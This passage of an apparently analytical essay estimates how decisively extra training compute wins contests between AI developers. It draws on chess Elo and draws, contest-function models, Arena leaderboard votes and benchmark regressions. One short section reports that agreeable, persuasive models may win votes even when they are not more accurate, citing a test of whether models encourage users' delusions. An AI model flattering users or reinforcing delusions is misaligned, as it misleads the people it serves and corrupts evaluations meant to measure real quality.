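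Another approach, which chess programmers call Wilo, leaves draws out of ratings. In the discussion *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, started by Blass (2021), Kaufman says that Wilo gains don't shrink with longer thinking time. As a shortcut, Kaufman estimates these gains by measuring the Elo gain with openings near the border between a win and a draw, then doubling it. Davidson's model gives the same factor of two when half the games between equally strong players end in draws.

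Further Stockfish tests support the view that gains persist when the draw rate is stable. The project gave each version 20% more time than an identical opponent. From version 5 to version 17.1, the gain stayed close to 30 Elo points, and about half the games in every match were draws. However, in a separate tournament of very fast games, the gain from 20% more time fell from 38 points for version 7 to 25 for version 15, even with unbalanced openings.

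### Hidden skill or perfect play

One interpretation of the shrinking Elo gains is that the skill gap remains but draws hide it. The steady win-to-loss odds support this, as does the gap's return when the openings are harder. An engine with more time still finds better moves, but its opponent's mistakes are rarely bad enough to lose from a balanced position.

The other is that further skill stops being useful as engines approach perfect play. If perfect play from both sides leads to a draw, as experts believe it does in chess, an engine that never makes a losing mistake can't be beaten. An opponent with a million times the compute would still score 50%. A ceiling doesn't require draws. Two perfect players of Hex, which can't end in a draw, would also score 50% each if they took turns moving first.

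In *Elo points gain from doubling time*, a poster called Don combines the two interpretations. He imagines a much-improved Komodo that rarely loses even to a perfect player, though the perfect player is in some abstract sense vastly superior. On this view, a small rating gap correctly describes the results but doesn't measure the difference in skill.

Checkers is an example of what happens near perfect play. In a match cited in the same thread, the program Cake beat Kingsrow by three wins to one, with 620 draws. The win-to-loss odds were 3:1, but the rating gap was only about one Elo point. Four decisive games are too few to show that Cake was better, and any advantage it had made little difference to the overall score.

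Chess engines have repeatedly been further from this limit than people expected. According to Schröder, some people predicted in the 1990s that every game would end in a draw once engines searched 14 plies (single moves by either player) ahead. Engines now search much deeper and still beat each other. Kai Laskos, extrapolating from the Komodo series in *Doubling of time control*, predicted that a doubling would gain nothing at a rating of 3700 to 3800. Stockfish 14 was rated about 3700 on Schröder's list and still gained from every doubling, although the two rating lists may not match.

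Other things being equal, longer thinking should also bring smaller improvements in the moves themselves, because an engine changes its choice of best move less often as it searches deeper. Searching one ply deeper used to multiply the work by three or four, but Schröder says that newer engines have cut this factor to between 1.5 and 2. Doubling the time therefore adds more than one ply instead of about half a ply, which may explain why the gain stayed near 70 points for so long even as engines improved.

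In Stockfish's own tests, searching eight plies instead of seven gained 191 Elo points, while searching 18 instead of 17 gained 52. The gain in normalized Elo also fell, from 263 to 105, so a higher draw rate can't explain the whole decline. But an extra ply tends to multiply the compute needed by a smaller factor at greater depths.

A low slope can mean either that a system is close to perfect or that the problem is far too hard for it. Blass gives the example of a game in which working out who has won takes 24 hours of calculation. An engine given two hours would do no better than an engine given one, because neither could tell good moves from bad.

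Chess therefore supports a narrower claim than the Elo figures suggest. Doubling an engine's thinking time still makes it several times as likely to win as to lose, but between the strongest engines this advantage decides only a small and shrinking share of games. The data don't show whether the win-to-loss odds would stay the same as engines approach perfect play.

### Contest functions with draws

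Economists have added draws to contest success functions in several ways. Blavatskyy (2010), in *Contest success function with the possibility of a draw*, sets out conditions for functions in which the contestants' chances of winning add up to less than one. The simplest version for two contestants is

p1 = x^r / (1 + x^r + y^r)

with the remaining probability, 1/(1 + x^r + y^r), going to a draw. The win-to-loss odds are again (x/y)^r. But draws become rarer as total effort rises, which is the opposite of what happens in chess. With r = 1 and efforts of 2 and 1, a quarter of contests end in draws. With efforts of 20 and 10, only 3% do.

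This pattern makes sense if a draw means nobody succeeded. Drugov and colleagues study contests in which the winner must also meet a minimum standard. In 2004, the US defense research agency DARPA offered a prize for the fastest driverless vehicle to complete a 142-mile course. The best entry covered 7.32 miles, so nobody won. More effort by every team would have made a winner more likely.

Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak (2019), in *Contests with draws*, propose a different function, which raises each contestant's chance in an ordinary contest to a power k:

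p1 = [x^r / (x^r + y^r)]^k

When k is 2, this describes a contest of two separate tasks, in which a side must win both to win overall and a split is a draw. Suppose r is 1 and one side makes twice the effort. It wins each task with probability 2/3, so overall it wins 44% of the time, draws 44% and loses 11%. Its odds among decisive contests are 4:1, compared with 2:1 in a single task, but its expected score is still 67%. In general, the decisive-game exponent is kr. With k = 2, the outcome probabilities match Davidson's model with ν = 2 and strengths proportional to effort raised to the power 2r.

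They also describe a model by Jia in which the winner must outperform every rival by a minimum gap. If the gap is a ratio, the two-contestant version has the same form as Rao and Kupper's model. Yıldızparlak found that Jia's model and the one with the power k both fit soccer results better than the type of model Blavatskyy studied. None of the three reproduces Glickman's finding that draws in chess become more common as skill rises.

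### What a draw means when there is one prize

In an AI race, a draw could mean that two developers reached the same capability at about the same time, or that neither reached it. Draws where both succeed might become more common as the developers gain compute, as in chess, while draws where neither succeeds should become less common, as in Blavatskyy's function. A high draw rate alone would not show how the race was progressing.

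The right exponent depends on what happens to the prize after a draw. Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak give each contestant an expected prize of

(chance of winning) + δ × (chance of a draw)

where δ is the value of a draw as a share of the full prize. Elo ratings implicitly set δ to one half. This is correct if the contestants split the prize equally, or if a coin toss decides who gets it. In Muller's first example, the stronger side then receives the prize 54.9% of the time, so its large advantage in decisive games is worth little.

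If nobody gets the prize in a draw, δ is 0. The stronger side's chance of winning is then 9.9% and the weaker side's is 0.1%. A lead in compute greatly improves one side's chance relative to the other's, but most likely neither wins.

If the contestants replay draws until one wins, the stronger side has a 99% chance of winning. Under Davidson's model, replaying draws gives exactly Tullock's formula with exponent r. The decisive-game exponent therefore applies to a race that continues until there is a winner, provided the compute ratio stays the same. If 90% of rounds were draws, the race would last ten rounds on average, and a developer that was behind could use that time to catch up.

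Draws can also change how hard contestants try. In Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak's model, allowing draws can make two equal rivals exert more effort even if a draw is worth nothing, because each has more to gain from winning conclusively. The Loury–Blavatskyy type of function gives the opposite result. When one side has limited resources in Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak's model, a more valuable draw reduces total effort. The richer side cuts its spending to make a draw more likely, and the poorer side lacks the resources to close the gap.

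## Estimating the slope from language-model leaderboards

Leaderboards use people to judge language models, because the models can't play each other the way Hex agents do. The best known is Arena, earlier called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its text leaderboard, with ratings based on 9.2 million votes. Some developers publish enough about their models to work out the training compute, and plotting rating against compute for those models gives an estimate of r.

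Comparisons within model families put r between about 0.1 and 0.3, below the exponents fitted to any of the games. A regression across models of different ages can easily give a value several times higher, mainly because newer models tend to use both more compute and better methods.

### From blind votes to ratings

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a site where a visitor types any prompt and two anonymous models answer it. The visitor can keep chatting with both before choosing a winner, "tie" or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings.

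Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. Each language model gets a coefficient ξ, the natural logarithm of its Bradley–Terry strength, so the log-odds that model 1 beats model 2 are ξ1 − ξ2. A tie counts as half a win for each side. Arena pairs similar models more often because their matchups are harder to predict. It corrects for this by giving more weight to votes on rarely shown pairs, so the ratings are computed as if every pair met equally often.

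The site originally updated ratings after every vote, as in chess. It switched in late 2023 because a language model, unlike a chess player, usually stays the same between votes, so old votes are as informative as new ones. LMArena has since published the code that calculates the ratings.

### The logarithm behind the scale

Dividing a slope by 400 gives r only if Arena uses the usual Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10:1. If Arena instead multiplied the natural-log coefficients by 400, the same lead would mean odds of e:1, or about 2.7:1, and every estimate of r would be lower by a factor of ln 10, or about 2.3.

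Arena's descriptions could confuse readers about which base its ratings use. LMSYS, the research group that launched the site, gave the base-10 formula in *Chatbot Arena* (2023). In a later technical post, Arena writes the model with the natural-log curve and says that it multiplies the coefficients by 400 and adds 1000, without mentioning a change of base. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) defines 400 points as 10:1 odds, yet converts a 50-point gap into a 53% chance of winning, which is the natural-log answer rather than the base-10 answer of 57%.

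The table compares the win rates implied by ratings from the late-2023 update to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* with the win rates that Chiang and colleagues reported soon afterwards. Each pair of models had about 2,000 to 3,000 votes.

| Pair | Rating gap | Predicted, base 10 | Predicted, natural log | Actual win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4 (June 2023) | 64 | 59% | 54% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 | 99 | 64% | 56% | 76% |
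| GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 105 | 65% | 57% | 77% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) and Claude 2.1 | 35 | 55% | 52% | 59% |

Base 10 is closer to the actual win rates in every row, so the usual conversion from slope to r applies. The actual win rates are even higher than base 10 gives, probably because they leave out ties, which pull the ratings closer together.

### Different sizes in one family

The cleanest comparison is between models of different sizes that one developer built at about the same time, with similar data and methods. Their training compute is roughly

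C = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Each parameter takes about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and about four more when training adjusts the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only these active parameters count.

Google's Gemma models suit this purpose because Google published the parameter and training token counts for the first three generations. The table combines these counts with a set of Arena text ratings from 2026.

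| Model | Release | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Compute (operations) | Arena rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 2B | Early 2024 | 2.5 | 3 | 4.5 × 10^22 | 1118 |
| Gemma 1 7B | Early 2024 | 8.5 | 6 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1167 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Mid-2024 | 2.6 | 2 | 3.1 × 10^22 | 1221 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Mid-2024 | 9.2 | 8 | 4.4 × 10^23 | 1277 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Mid-2024 | 27.2 | 13 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 1298 |
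| Gemma 3 4B | March 2025 | 4 | 4 | 9.6 × 10^22 | 1308 |
| Gemma 3 12B | March 2025 | 12 | 12 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 1349 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 27 | 14 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 1374 |

The largest Gemma 3 model took 24 times as much compute to train as the smallest, or 1.37 tenfold increases, and its rating is 66 points higher. That is 48 points per tenfold increase. A least-squares line through all three models gives 47, so

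r = 47/400 = 0.12

Arena's margins of error for the three ratings imply a slope of about 0.09 to 0.14. A model with twice its rival's compute would win 52% of votes, and one with ten times as much would win 57%. To win 90%, it would need more than 100 million times as much, far beyond any range in which this line could hold.

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 is a newer family of three mixture-of-experts models: Nano, with 3 billion active parameters; Super, with 12 billion (described in *Open-Source Speed Demon*); and Ultra, with 55 billion. *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big* reports that Nvidia trained Nano and Super on 25 trillion tokens each and Ultra on 20 trillion. Ultra therefore took about 15 times as much compute as Nano.

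Arena's November page gives ranks but not ratings for these models. Gemma models with known ratings rank above and below each one, so the ranks still bound the ratings. Nano ranked 282nd, between Gemma 3n E4B (1328 points) and Gemma 3 4B (1308). Ultra ranked 124th, between a Gemma 4 model (1449) and Gemma 3 27B (1374). Ultra's lead over Nano was therefore between about 46 and 141 points, which puts r between 0.10 and 0.30.

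The same method works for Meta's Llama 3.1, which spans a larger range of compute. The version with 405 billion parameters took about 50 times as much compute as the version with 8 billion. It led the smaller version by about 50 to 130 Elo points, so r is between 0.07 and 0.19.

Chiang and colleagues published the results of direct matches between models in an older family, Llama 2. These results give r without a rating scale. Meta trained all three sizes on 2 trillion tokens, so the compute ratio between any two equals the ratio of their parameter counts.

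| Match | Compute ratio | Votes | Larger model's win rate | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B and 13B | 5.4 | 383 | 61% | 0.27 |
| 70B and 7B | 10 | 134 | 58% | 0.14 |
| 13B and 7B | 1.9 | 251 | 53% | 0.19 |

Weighting each match by how much information it carries gives r = 0.21, with a 95% interval from about 0.12 to 0.31. The 70B model did slightly worse against the 7B model than against the 13B one, but with so few votes this could easily be chance. If these win rates leave out ties, we should expect an exponent somewhat above Gemma's.

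### Comparing models across developers

A single family has only a few models. Most of the data come from comparisons across developers and years, which require a regression such as

rating = α + K log10(C) + g × (release date) + error

Here K is the slope we want, and g is the number of points per year that models gain at a fixed level of compute. Without the date term, the estimated slope also includes gains from everything else that improved as compute grew. It exceeds K by g times the average number of years between models whose compute differs tenfold.

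The Gemma models show how large this error can be. A single line fitted to all eight ratings, ignoring their dates, rises by 85 points per tenfold increase in compute, which gives an r of 0.21. Fitting a separate starting level for each generation, with one shared slope, lowers the slope to 46 points. Ignoring the dates therefore almost doubles r, even though one company made all the models within about a year. Gemma 3 4B used a third of the compute of Gemma 1 7B but is rated 141 points higher.

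If the companies with the most compute also have the best researchers and data, an estimate of K from a regression across developers will include some of that advantage. Giving each developer its own intercept removes this bias, but the estimate then depends on the few developers that release models in several sizes.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) fitted Arena ratings to compute without a date term. They used only frontier models, those that scored at least as high as every model with less compute. A straight line explained more than 91% of the variation in ratings, whether they plotted ratings against release date or the logarithm of compute. Frontier compute rose steadily over time, so it is hard to tell from these fits which of the two is responsible for the rise in ratings.

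Pimpale and colleagues also adjusted compute for overtraining. Developers often train a small model on far more data than would be best for its compute budget, because a small model is cheaper to run. They therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss under a scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues. Applied to Gemma 3, this adjustment raises the compute ratio between the largest and smallest models from 24 to about 32, and lowers r only from 0.12 to 0.11.

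Pimpale and colleagues tested their formulas by fitting them to earlier models and forecasting benchmark scores for newer ones. Predicting Arena ratings from compute, and then scores from those ratings, gave the largest error of the six methods, about 20 percentage points. Using release date instead of compute cut the error to under 10 points. The relation between compute and ratings was apparently less stable than its close fit suggested.

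Their line for release date rises by about 159 points a year, which gives a rough but untrustworthy estimate of the exponent r. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute of large training runs doubles every nine months. If only compute improved, ratings would rise by 397 points per tenfold increase in compute, and r would be 0.99. But *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. Including these gains as growth in effective compute lowers r to 0.47.

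Even 0.47 is well above the slopes within families. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant. The estimate of better methods measures improvement in predicting text, and fine-tuning can make answers more appealing without improving that prediction. At the slope within families, it would take about 5,000 times more compute to gain the 170 points that Gemma gained at equal compute between its first and third generations, which is more than any plausible gain in training efficiency over 13 months.

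### Which way the biases run

**Better methods.** Even a date term may not remove the effect of better methods, because developers improve at different speeds. Fine-tuning alone can move a rating as much as a tenfold increase in compute does. Google's revised version of Gemma 1 7B, with new fine-tuning, is rated 40 points above the original. In late 2023, LMSYS listed four models that different teams had fine-tuned from the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Their ratings ran from 1045 to 1083, and three were above Llama 2 70B (1069). If larger developers fine-tune better, the measured slope is too high.

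This can also happen within a family. Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra after Nano and trained it on newer data. In an experiment reported in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, adding one collection of synthetic legal data to Nano's training raised its average score on legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7. Some of Ultra's lead may therefore come from better data.

Distillation trains one model to imitate the outputs of another, usually larger, model. It lowers the measured slope because small models benefit from compute that isn't counted in their own totals. Google used distillation for all the Gemma 3 models, and Meta fine-tuned its smaller Llama 2 models on answers from the 70B version. If distillation added 50 points to Gemma 3 4B's rating and nothing to the 27B model's, the slope without it would have been about 84 points, and r would have been 0.21. The lower slope is still the relevant one if the trailing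 developer in a race can train on the leader's outputs.

Developers no longer publish the training compute of most frontier models, which is why Pimpale and colleagues based their main forecasts on release dates. Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains a table of compute figures with a confidence level for each. Random errors in these figures flatten the measured slope. If the base-10 logarithm of true compute has a standard deviation of 0.7 across models, and a typical estimate is wrong by a factor of three, the measured slope will be about a third too low. If analysts guess that a model had a lot of compute because it performs well, this steepens the measured slope.

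**Run-time reasoning.** If models with more training compute also reason for longer before they answer, some of the slope is due to the reasoning rather than the training. On Arena's text leaderboard, however, the benefit of reasoning is small. In November 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1503 points at high reasoning effort and 1496 on its ordinary setting. Claude Opus 4.7 also gained only seven points. The reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B ranked 173rd, below the version that answers directly, which ranked 136th.

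Models compared within a family also differ in run-time compute. Gemma 3 27B, for example, uses about seven times as many operations per generated token as the 4B model. The slope therefore reflects the benefits of both training and running a larger network, as it does for the Connect Four agents.

Developers rarely release a model that turned out badly, and the effect on the slope depends on the standard they apply. If every model must meet the same standard, more of the small ones will fail, and the small ones released will be unusually good for their size, which makes the slope too low. If the standard rises with size, the slope may be right, but the ratings still leave out failed runs, as they did for the game-playing agents.

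### The dispute over private testing

Developers can also test several versions of a model on Arena before release and choose the best one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The paper argues that choosing the best score from many tests inflates ratings, and that only a few large companies used private testing heavily. In one of its simulations, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

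Arena replied to that simulation in *Feedback on Figure 7*. In Arena's own simulation, which used real votes to compare up to 50 identical versions, the scores differed negligibly. Arena argued that Singh and colleagues had drawn scores from a bell curve whose width they had chosen themselves, and that this width determined the result. Arena said the true bias grows only with the square root of log(M)/n, where M is the number of versions and n is the number of votes for each, and shrinks as new votes arrive after release.

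Arena is roughly right that luck adds an order of magnitude less than 100 points to the rating of the best of several versions. With 3,000 votes, the lowest number it cites, a rating has a standard error of about six points. The best of 20 identical versions would therefore score about 12 points too high on average, and the best of 50 about 14.

But versions usually aren't identical. The four fine-tuned Mistral models had a standard deviation of 17 points. If a developer's private versions varied that much, the best of 20 would be about 32 points better than the average. Arena considers choosing the best version legitimate because it thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model. Voters do prefer the chosen version, so the gain is real in that sense.

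Whether or not the gain is fair, it can bias the estimate of r. At Gemma's slope, a developer that tests 20 versions could gain about as much as it would from five times the training compute. If the developers with the most compute also do the most testing, a regression across developers will include the gains from testing in the estimated effect of compute. Within a model family, the bias could go in either direction, depending on which model sizes the developer tested more.

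Singh and colleagues also objected to unequal access to data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about 20% of all the data from Arena, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. A developer with more of this data can train its models to please Arena's visitors. This again raises the slope if developers with more compute also tend to get more of the data.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) limits the leaderboard to models that are generally available to the public. This limit matters because Meta reached second place in April 2025 with an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, and the version it released to the public ranked far lower from the start. The public version ranked 260th in November 2026, though many newer models had joined the list by then.

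### What the votes measure

Arena describes its text leaderboard as a test of "everyday chat". A small model can answer many everyday prompts well, so extra compute has little effect on those votes. In November 2026, the 15 highest-rated models were within 34 points of each other, so the first would beat the fifteenth only 55% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was one point below the older and cheaper Claude Opus 4.6. No OpenAI model was in the top 15, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was well ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in the robot-design contest described earlier.

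Ratings have also been rising more slowly. In mid-2025, leading models were above the line that Pimpale and colleagues had fitted to ratings by release date. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had 1,455 points, 71 above it. Extended to November 2026, the line reaches about 1,610, but the top model had 1,527. Arena changed its methods in the meantime, so a change in the rating scale may explain some of the shortfall.

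Voters also respond to presentation. They may prefer a longer answer, or one with headings and lists, even if its content is no better. Arena adjusts for this with style control, which adds the difference in style to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds of winning = (ξ1 − ξ2) + β(z1 − z2)

where z measures features such as length and formatting, and β is their effect on votes. The adjusted coefficients estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

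Adjusting for style could raise or lower r. If larger models write longer answers, style explains part of their lead, and the adjustment lowers r. If developers tune small models to write long, heavily formatted answers, the adjustment raises r. It could also overcorrect. A larger model may write more because it knows more, in which case the adjustment removes some of the advantage that compute provided.

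Persuasiveness is harder to adjust for. Visitors often can't check an answer, so they may vote for the one that sounds more confident or agrees with them. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on Spiral-Bench, a test of whether a model encourages users' delusions, which fits the idea that agreeable models win votes. This is weak evidence, since other leading models of the time were also above the trend. But Chiang and colleagues found that visitors' votes agreed well with expert raters' votes, though experts may also like a confident answer. If compute makes models more persuasive as well as more accurate, the slope measures both effects.

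### Voters who disagree

A Bradley–Terry model treats upsets as luck, but they may only reflect differences in what voters want. Moondra and colleagues analysed about 89,000 Arena comparisons between 52 models in 116 languages. They found that 72% of the decisive votes cancelled out, each matched by another voter's opposite choice between the same two models. They concluded that the overall ranking is largely misleading.

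The 72% is less surprising than it sounds. If 64% of voters prefer one model and 36% prefer the other, the 36% cancel out an equal share of the 64%, so 72% of the votes cancel out. Chance would produce this split even if every voter had the same tastes.

Their evidence on language is stronger. Rankings fitted separately to each language or language family predicted that group's votes much better than the overall ranking did. Grok 4, one of the top five models overall, came last of the 52 among speakers of Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. The ratings were also much more spread out within language groups than within random groups of votes.

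Moondra and colleagues report that grouping by language increased this spread by two orders of magnitude. The larger spread doesn't reliably measure the strength of people's preferences, because some groups had as few as 50 votes for up to 52 models. With so few votes, a model could easily win every comparison it appeared in, and a Bradley–Terry fit then puts no upper limit on its strength. Moondra and colleagues also judged the rankings on the same votes they used to fit them, which favours small groups.

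Disagreement among voters lowers the measured exponent. Suppose that r is 1 for half of the voters, while the other half don't care about anything that compute improves and choose at random. A model with twice its rival's compute wins 67% of votes from the first group and 50% from the second, or 58% overall, which gives an apparent r of 0.49. With ten times the compute, the model wins 70% overall, and the apparent r falls to 0.38. Even if the exponent measured on Arena is low, the exponent among people with demanding tasks could therefore be much higher.

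### The exponent that the votes support

The votes support an r of about 0.1 to 0.3 for training compute. The Gemma ratings fit the lower end of that range, and the direct Llama 2 matches fit the middle. The upper end allows for some of the help that small models get from distillation. Higher values, such as the 0.99 from release dates, include the effect of years of better methods as well as that of compute.

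With an r in this range, a model with ten times its rival's training compute would win 56% to 67% of votes. Here r is the exponent for one visitor's blind choice between two answers, usually to an everyday prompt. It would apply to a market in which each customer picked a model after a single comparison.

Contests that combine many votes are much more decisive than single votes. At Gemma's exponent of 0.12, a model with ten times the compute wins 57% of individual votes. In a majority vote of 101 independent voters, it would win about 91% of the time, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1. A company that tests two models on thousands of its own tasks before choosing one would be combining many results in the same way, so even a small average advantage could decide its choice.

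## Estimating the slope from benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing language models. Benchmark scores can be used to estimate r without matches or votes, because each question can be treated as a contest that one model wins if it answers correctly and the other doesn't. Most estimates of r for training compute fall between about 0.15 and 0.5, somewhat above those from votes. But the value depends heavily on the benchmark and may be close to 1 on some.

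### From test scores to odds

The Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for human exams, gives every test-taker a skill θ and every question a difficulty δ. The chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

The log-odds of solving a question are therefore skill minus difficulty. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the question as the opponent.

Two models that answer the same questions also follow the Bradley–Terry model against each other. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) credits this result to Andrich, who noted it in 1978. Suppose that model 1 solves a question with probability p1 and model 2 with probability p2, and that their luck is independent. Only model 1 solves it with probability p1(1 − p2), and only model 2 with probability p2(1 − p1). If exactly one of them solves it, the odds that it was model 1 are

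p1(1 − p2) / [p2(1 − p1)] = e^(θ1 − δ) / e^(θ2 − δ) = e^(θ1 − θ2)

A question's difficulty cancels out when we look only at cases where exactly one of the two models solves it. Suppose the weaker model solves an easy question 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. The stronger model has twice the odds on each, so it solves them 94.7% and 18.2% of the time. Exactly one model solves the easy question 14% of the time and the hard question 25% of the time. In those cases, the odds are 2:1 that the stronger model solved it, for both questions.

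If skill grows with the logarithm of compute, so that θ = a ln C, these odds are (C1/C2)^a. This is Tullock's contest with r = a. Researchers usually report the gain in log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute, so the conversion is

r = (log-odds per tenfold increase in compute) / 2.303

Questions that both models solve or both miss are like draws in chess. The calculation leaves them out, so r here is a decisive-game exponent.

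Epoch AI has published scores for Meta's Llama 3.1 models on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 22% of them, the 70-billion model 39%, and the 405-billion model 45%. The largest model used about 50 times as much compute as the smallest, and its log-odds of solving a problem were 1.07 higher, so r = 1.07 / ln 50 = 0.27. Arena's votes give an r between 0.07 and 0.19 for the same two models.

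### What average scores hide

The Llama calculation treats the whole test as one question, which makes r too low if the questions differ in difficulty. Suppose half the questions on a test are like the easy one above and half are like the hard one. The weaker model scores 50% and the stronger one 56.5%. The stronger model has twice the odds on every question, but its average score implies only 1.3 times the odds. If the stronger model had twice the compute, the calculation would give an r of 0.37 instead of 1.

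Averaging over questions flattens the slope because most questions are either too easy or too hard for a small gain in skill to affect the score much. The wider the range of difficulty, the flatter the slope. If difficulties follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale, the slope at a score of 50% is about 40% too low.

Guessing has a similar effect on weak models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) points out that on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question, a model that knows nothing gets about 25%, which compresses the log-odds of weaker models. Two models that know 10% and 20% of the answers and guess the rest would score 32.5% and 40%. The log-odds of their scores differ by only 0.33, compared with 0.81 for the shares of answers they know.

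Subtracting the score expected from guessing and rescaling the rest corrects for this, but it can't recover a skill gap when a model scores at chance level. Llama 3.1 8B scored 25% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, which is no better than chance. Its corrected score is zero, so the log-odds are minus infinity and r can't be calculated.

Analysing each question separately avoids the problem with averages. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, did this for 6,612 saved versions of small language models, with between 4 million and 1 billion parameters, on 37,682 multiple-choice questions. They wrote the average score as

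(1/N) × Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−d(a log C + b − z)))

where N is the number of questions, z is a question's difficulty and d is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The Rasch model is the case where d is always 1.

They found that skill grew roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, as the ratio form requires. They also estimated each model's skill from the easier questions alone and used that to predict its scores on the harder ones. The predictions were generally close, which suggests that difficulty cancels out in practice as well as in the algebra. However, the method produced no useful trend on three of the ten benchmarks, where the questions were too alike to separate the models well.

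When discrimination varies, r also varies from question to question. If only one of the two models solves a question, the odds that it was model 1 become e^(d(θ1 − θ2)), so compute is twice as decisive on a question with d = 2 as on one with d = 1. Two models with equal scores can also differ in estimated skill. In an example from *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), two models both score 83.3% but have estimated skills of 1.2 and 0.6, which implies odds of 1.8:1 on a question with d = 1. The Rasch model would have given them the same skill, because its estimates depend only on how many of the questions a model solves.

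Averages can also hide how decisive run-time compute is. If a model gets k attempts at a question and each succeeds with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, doubling the attempts from 10 to 20 multiplies the odds of success by 2.1, an exponent of 1.07, while doubling them from 100 to 200 multiplies the odds by 3.7, an exponent of 1.9. Truong and colleagues cite work showing that scores on whole benchmarks improve much more slowly than success on a single question, because a few extremely hard questions remain unsolved. The calculation assumes that someone can recognise the correct attempt.

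### A regression on 809 models

The largest study of compute and benchmark scores is by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. After correcting the scores for guessing, they fitted

log-odds of the score = constant + β log10(C) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

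The period effect measures improvements that all developers share. The developer effect, the "secret sauce" of the title, is an advantage that one company has at any level of compute, such as better data. The model effect is whatever remains.

The slope β was 0.79, so r is 0.34. When exactly one of two models solves a question, it is the one with more compute 56% of the time if that model has twice the compute, and 69% of the time if it has ten times the compute. The standard error of the slope was 0.19, which gives a 95% interval for r of roughly 0.18 to 0.51. The interval is wide for 809 models, partly because many of them are modified versions of the same base model. These versions have different scores but almost the same compute, so they provide little information about the slope.

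Mertens and colleagues then estimated how much of the best models' performance comes from compute. Their estimates were 77% for Llama 2 70B, the top model in the first of their three periods, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model in the last. They conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance differences at the frontier.

These percentages depend on where the count of compute starts. The study's coefficients reproduce both of them if the count starts at about 10^18 operations, a tiny amount for a language model. Starting at 10^22 would lower compute's share to about 52% for Llama 2 70B and 81% for GPT-4.5. Neither starting point shows how much of the gap between two rival models from the same date is due to compute. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in performance, developer effects explained 14%, and 47% remained as differences between individual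 models. Among ten major developers, compute explained 45%.

The change between the two top models is easier to interpret because it doesn't need a starting point. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and developer effects 0.3, while the model effect subtracted 1.3. Mertens and colleagues infer that GPT-4.5 used its compute relatively inefficiently. They may instead have overestimated its compute, since OpenAI hasn't published the figure and they relied on an outside estimate. If that estimate were ten times too high, compute would have contributed only 2.1, and the negative model effect would shrink to about 0.5. When they left out all such estimates, compute remained the largest contributor at the frontier.

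The regression also converts differences in method into equivalent amounts of compute, with an effect of δ in log-odds equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(δ/β). Shared progress over the whole period was equivalent to 7.5 times the compute, and Microsoft's developer effect, relative to small developers, to about 60 times. The largest differences were between individual models. After allowing for developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency performed as if it had 41 times the compute of one at the 10th percentile. With equal compute, the more efficient model would have odds of about 3.6:1. On MATH Level 5, the gap in efficiency was 186-fold.

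Differences this large make compute alone a worse predictor of the winner, but they don't change r. They also result partly from a low slope, because when extra compute adds little to a score, even a modest improvement in method is equivalent to a large increase in compute.

The slope is steeper for small models than for large ones. Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' 122 models at the median compute. The slope was 1.10 in the lower half and 0.47 in the upper half, so r falls from 0.48 to 0.20. The difference is more than twice its standard error. It may mean that compute becomes less decisive as models grow, as in a contest with saturating returns. But compute figures are least reliable for the largest models, and random errors in them also flatten a slope. Mertens and colleagues found no sign that the slope fell over time. It was slightly higher in the two later periods,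 but the increase was not statistically significant.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

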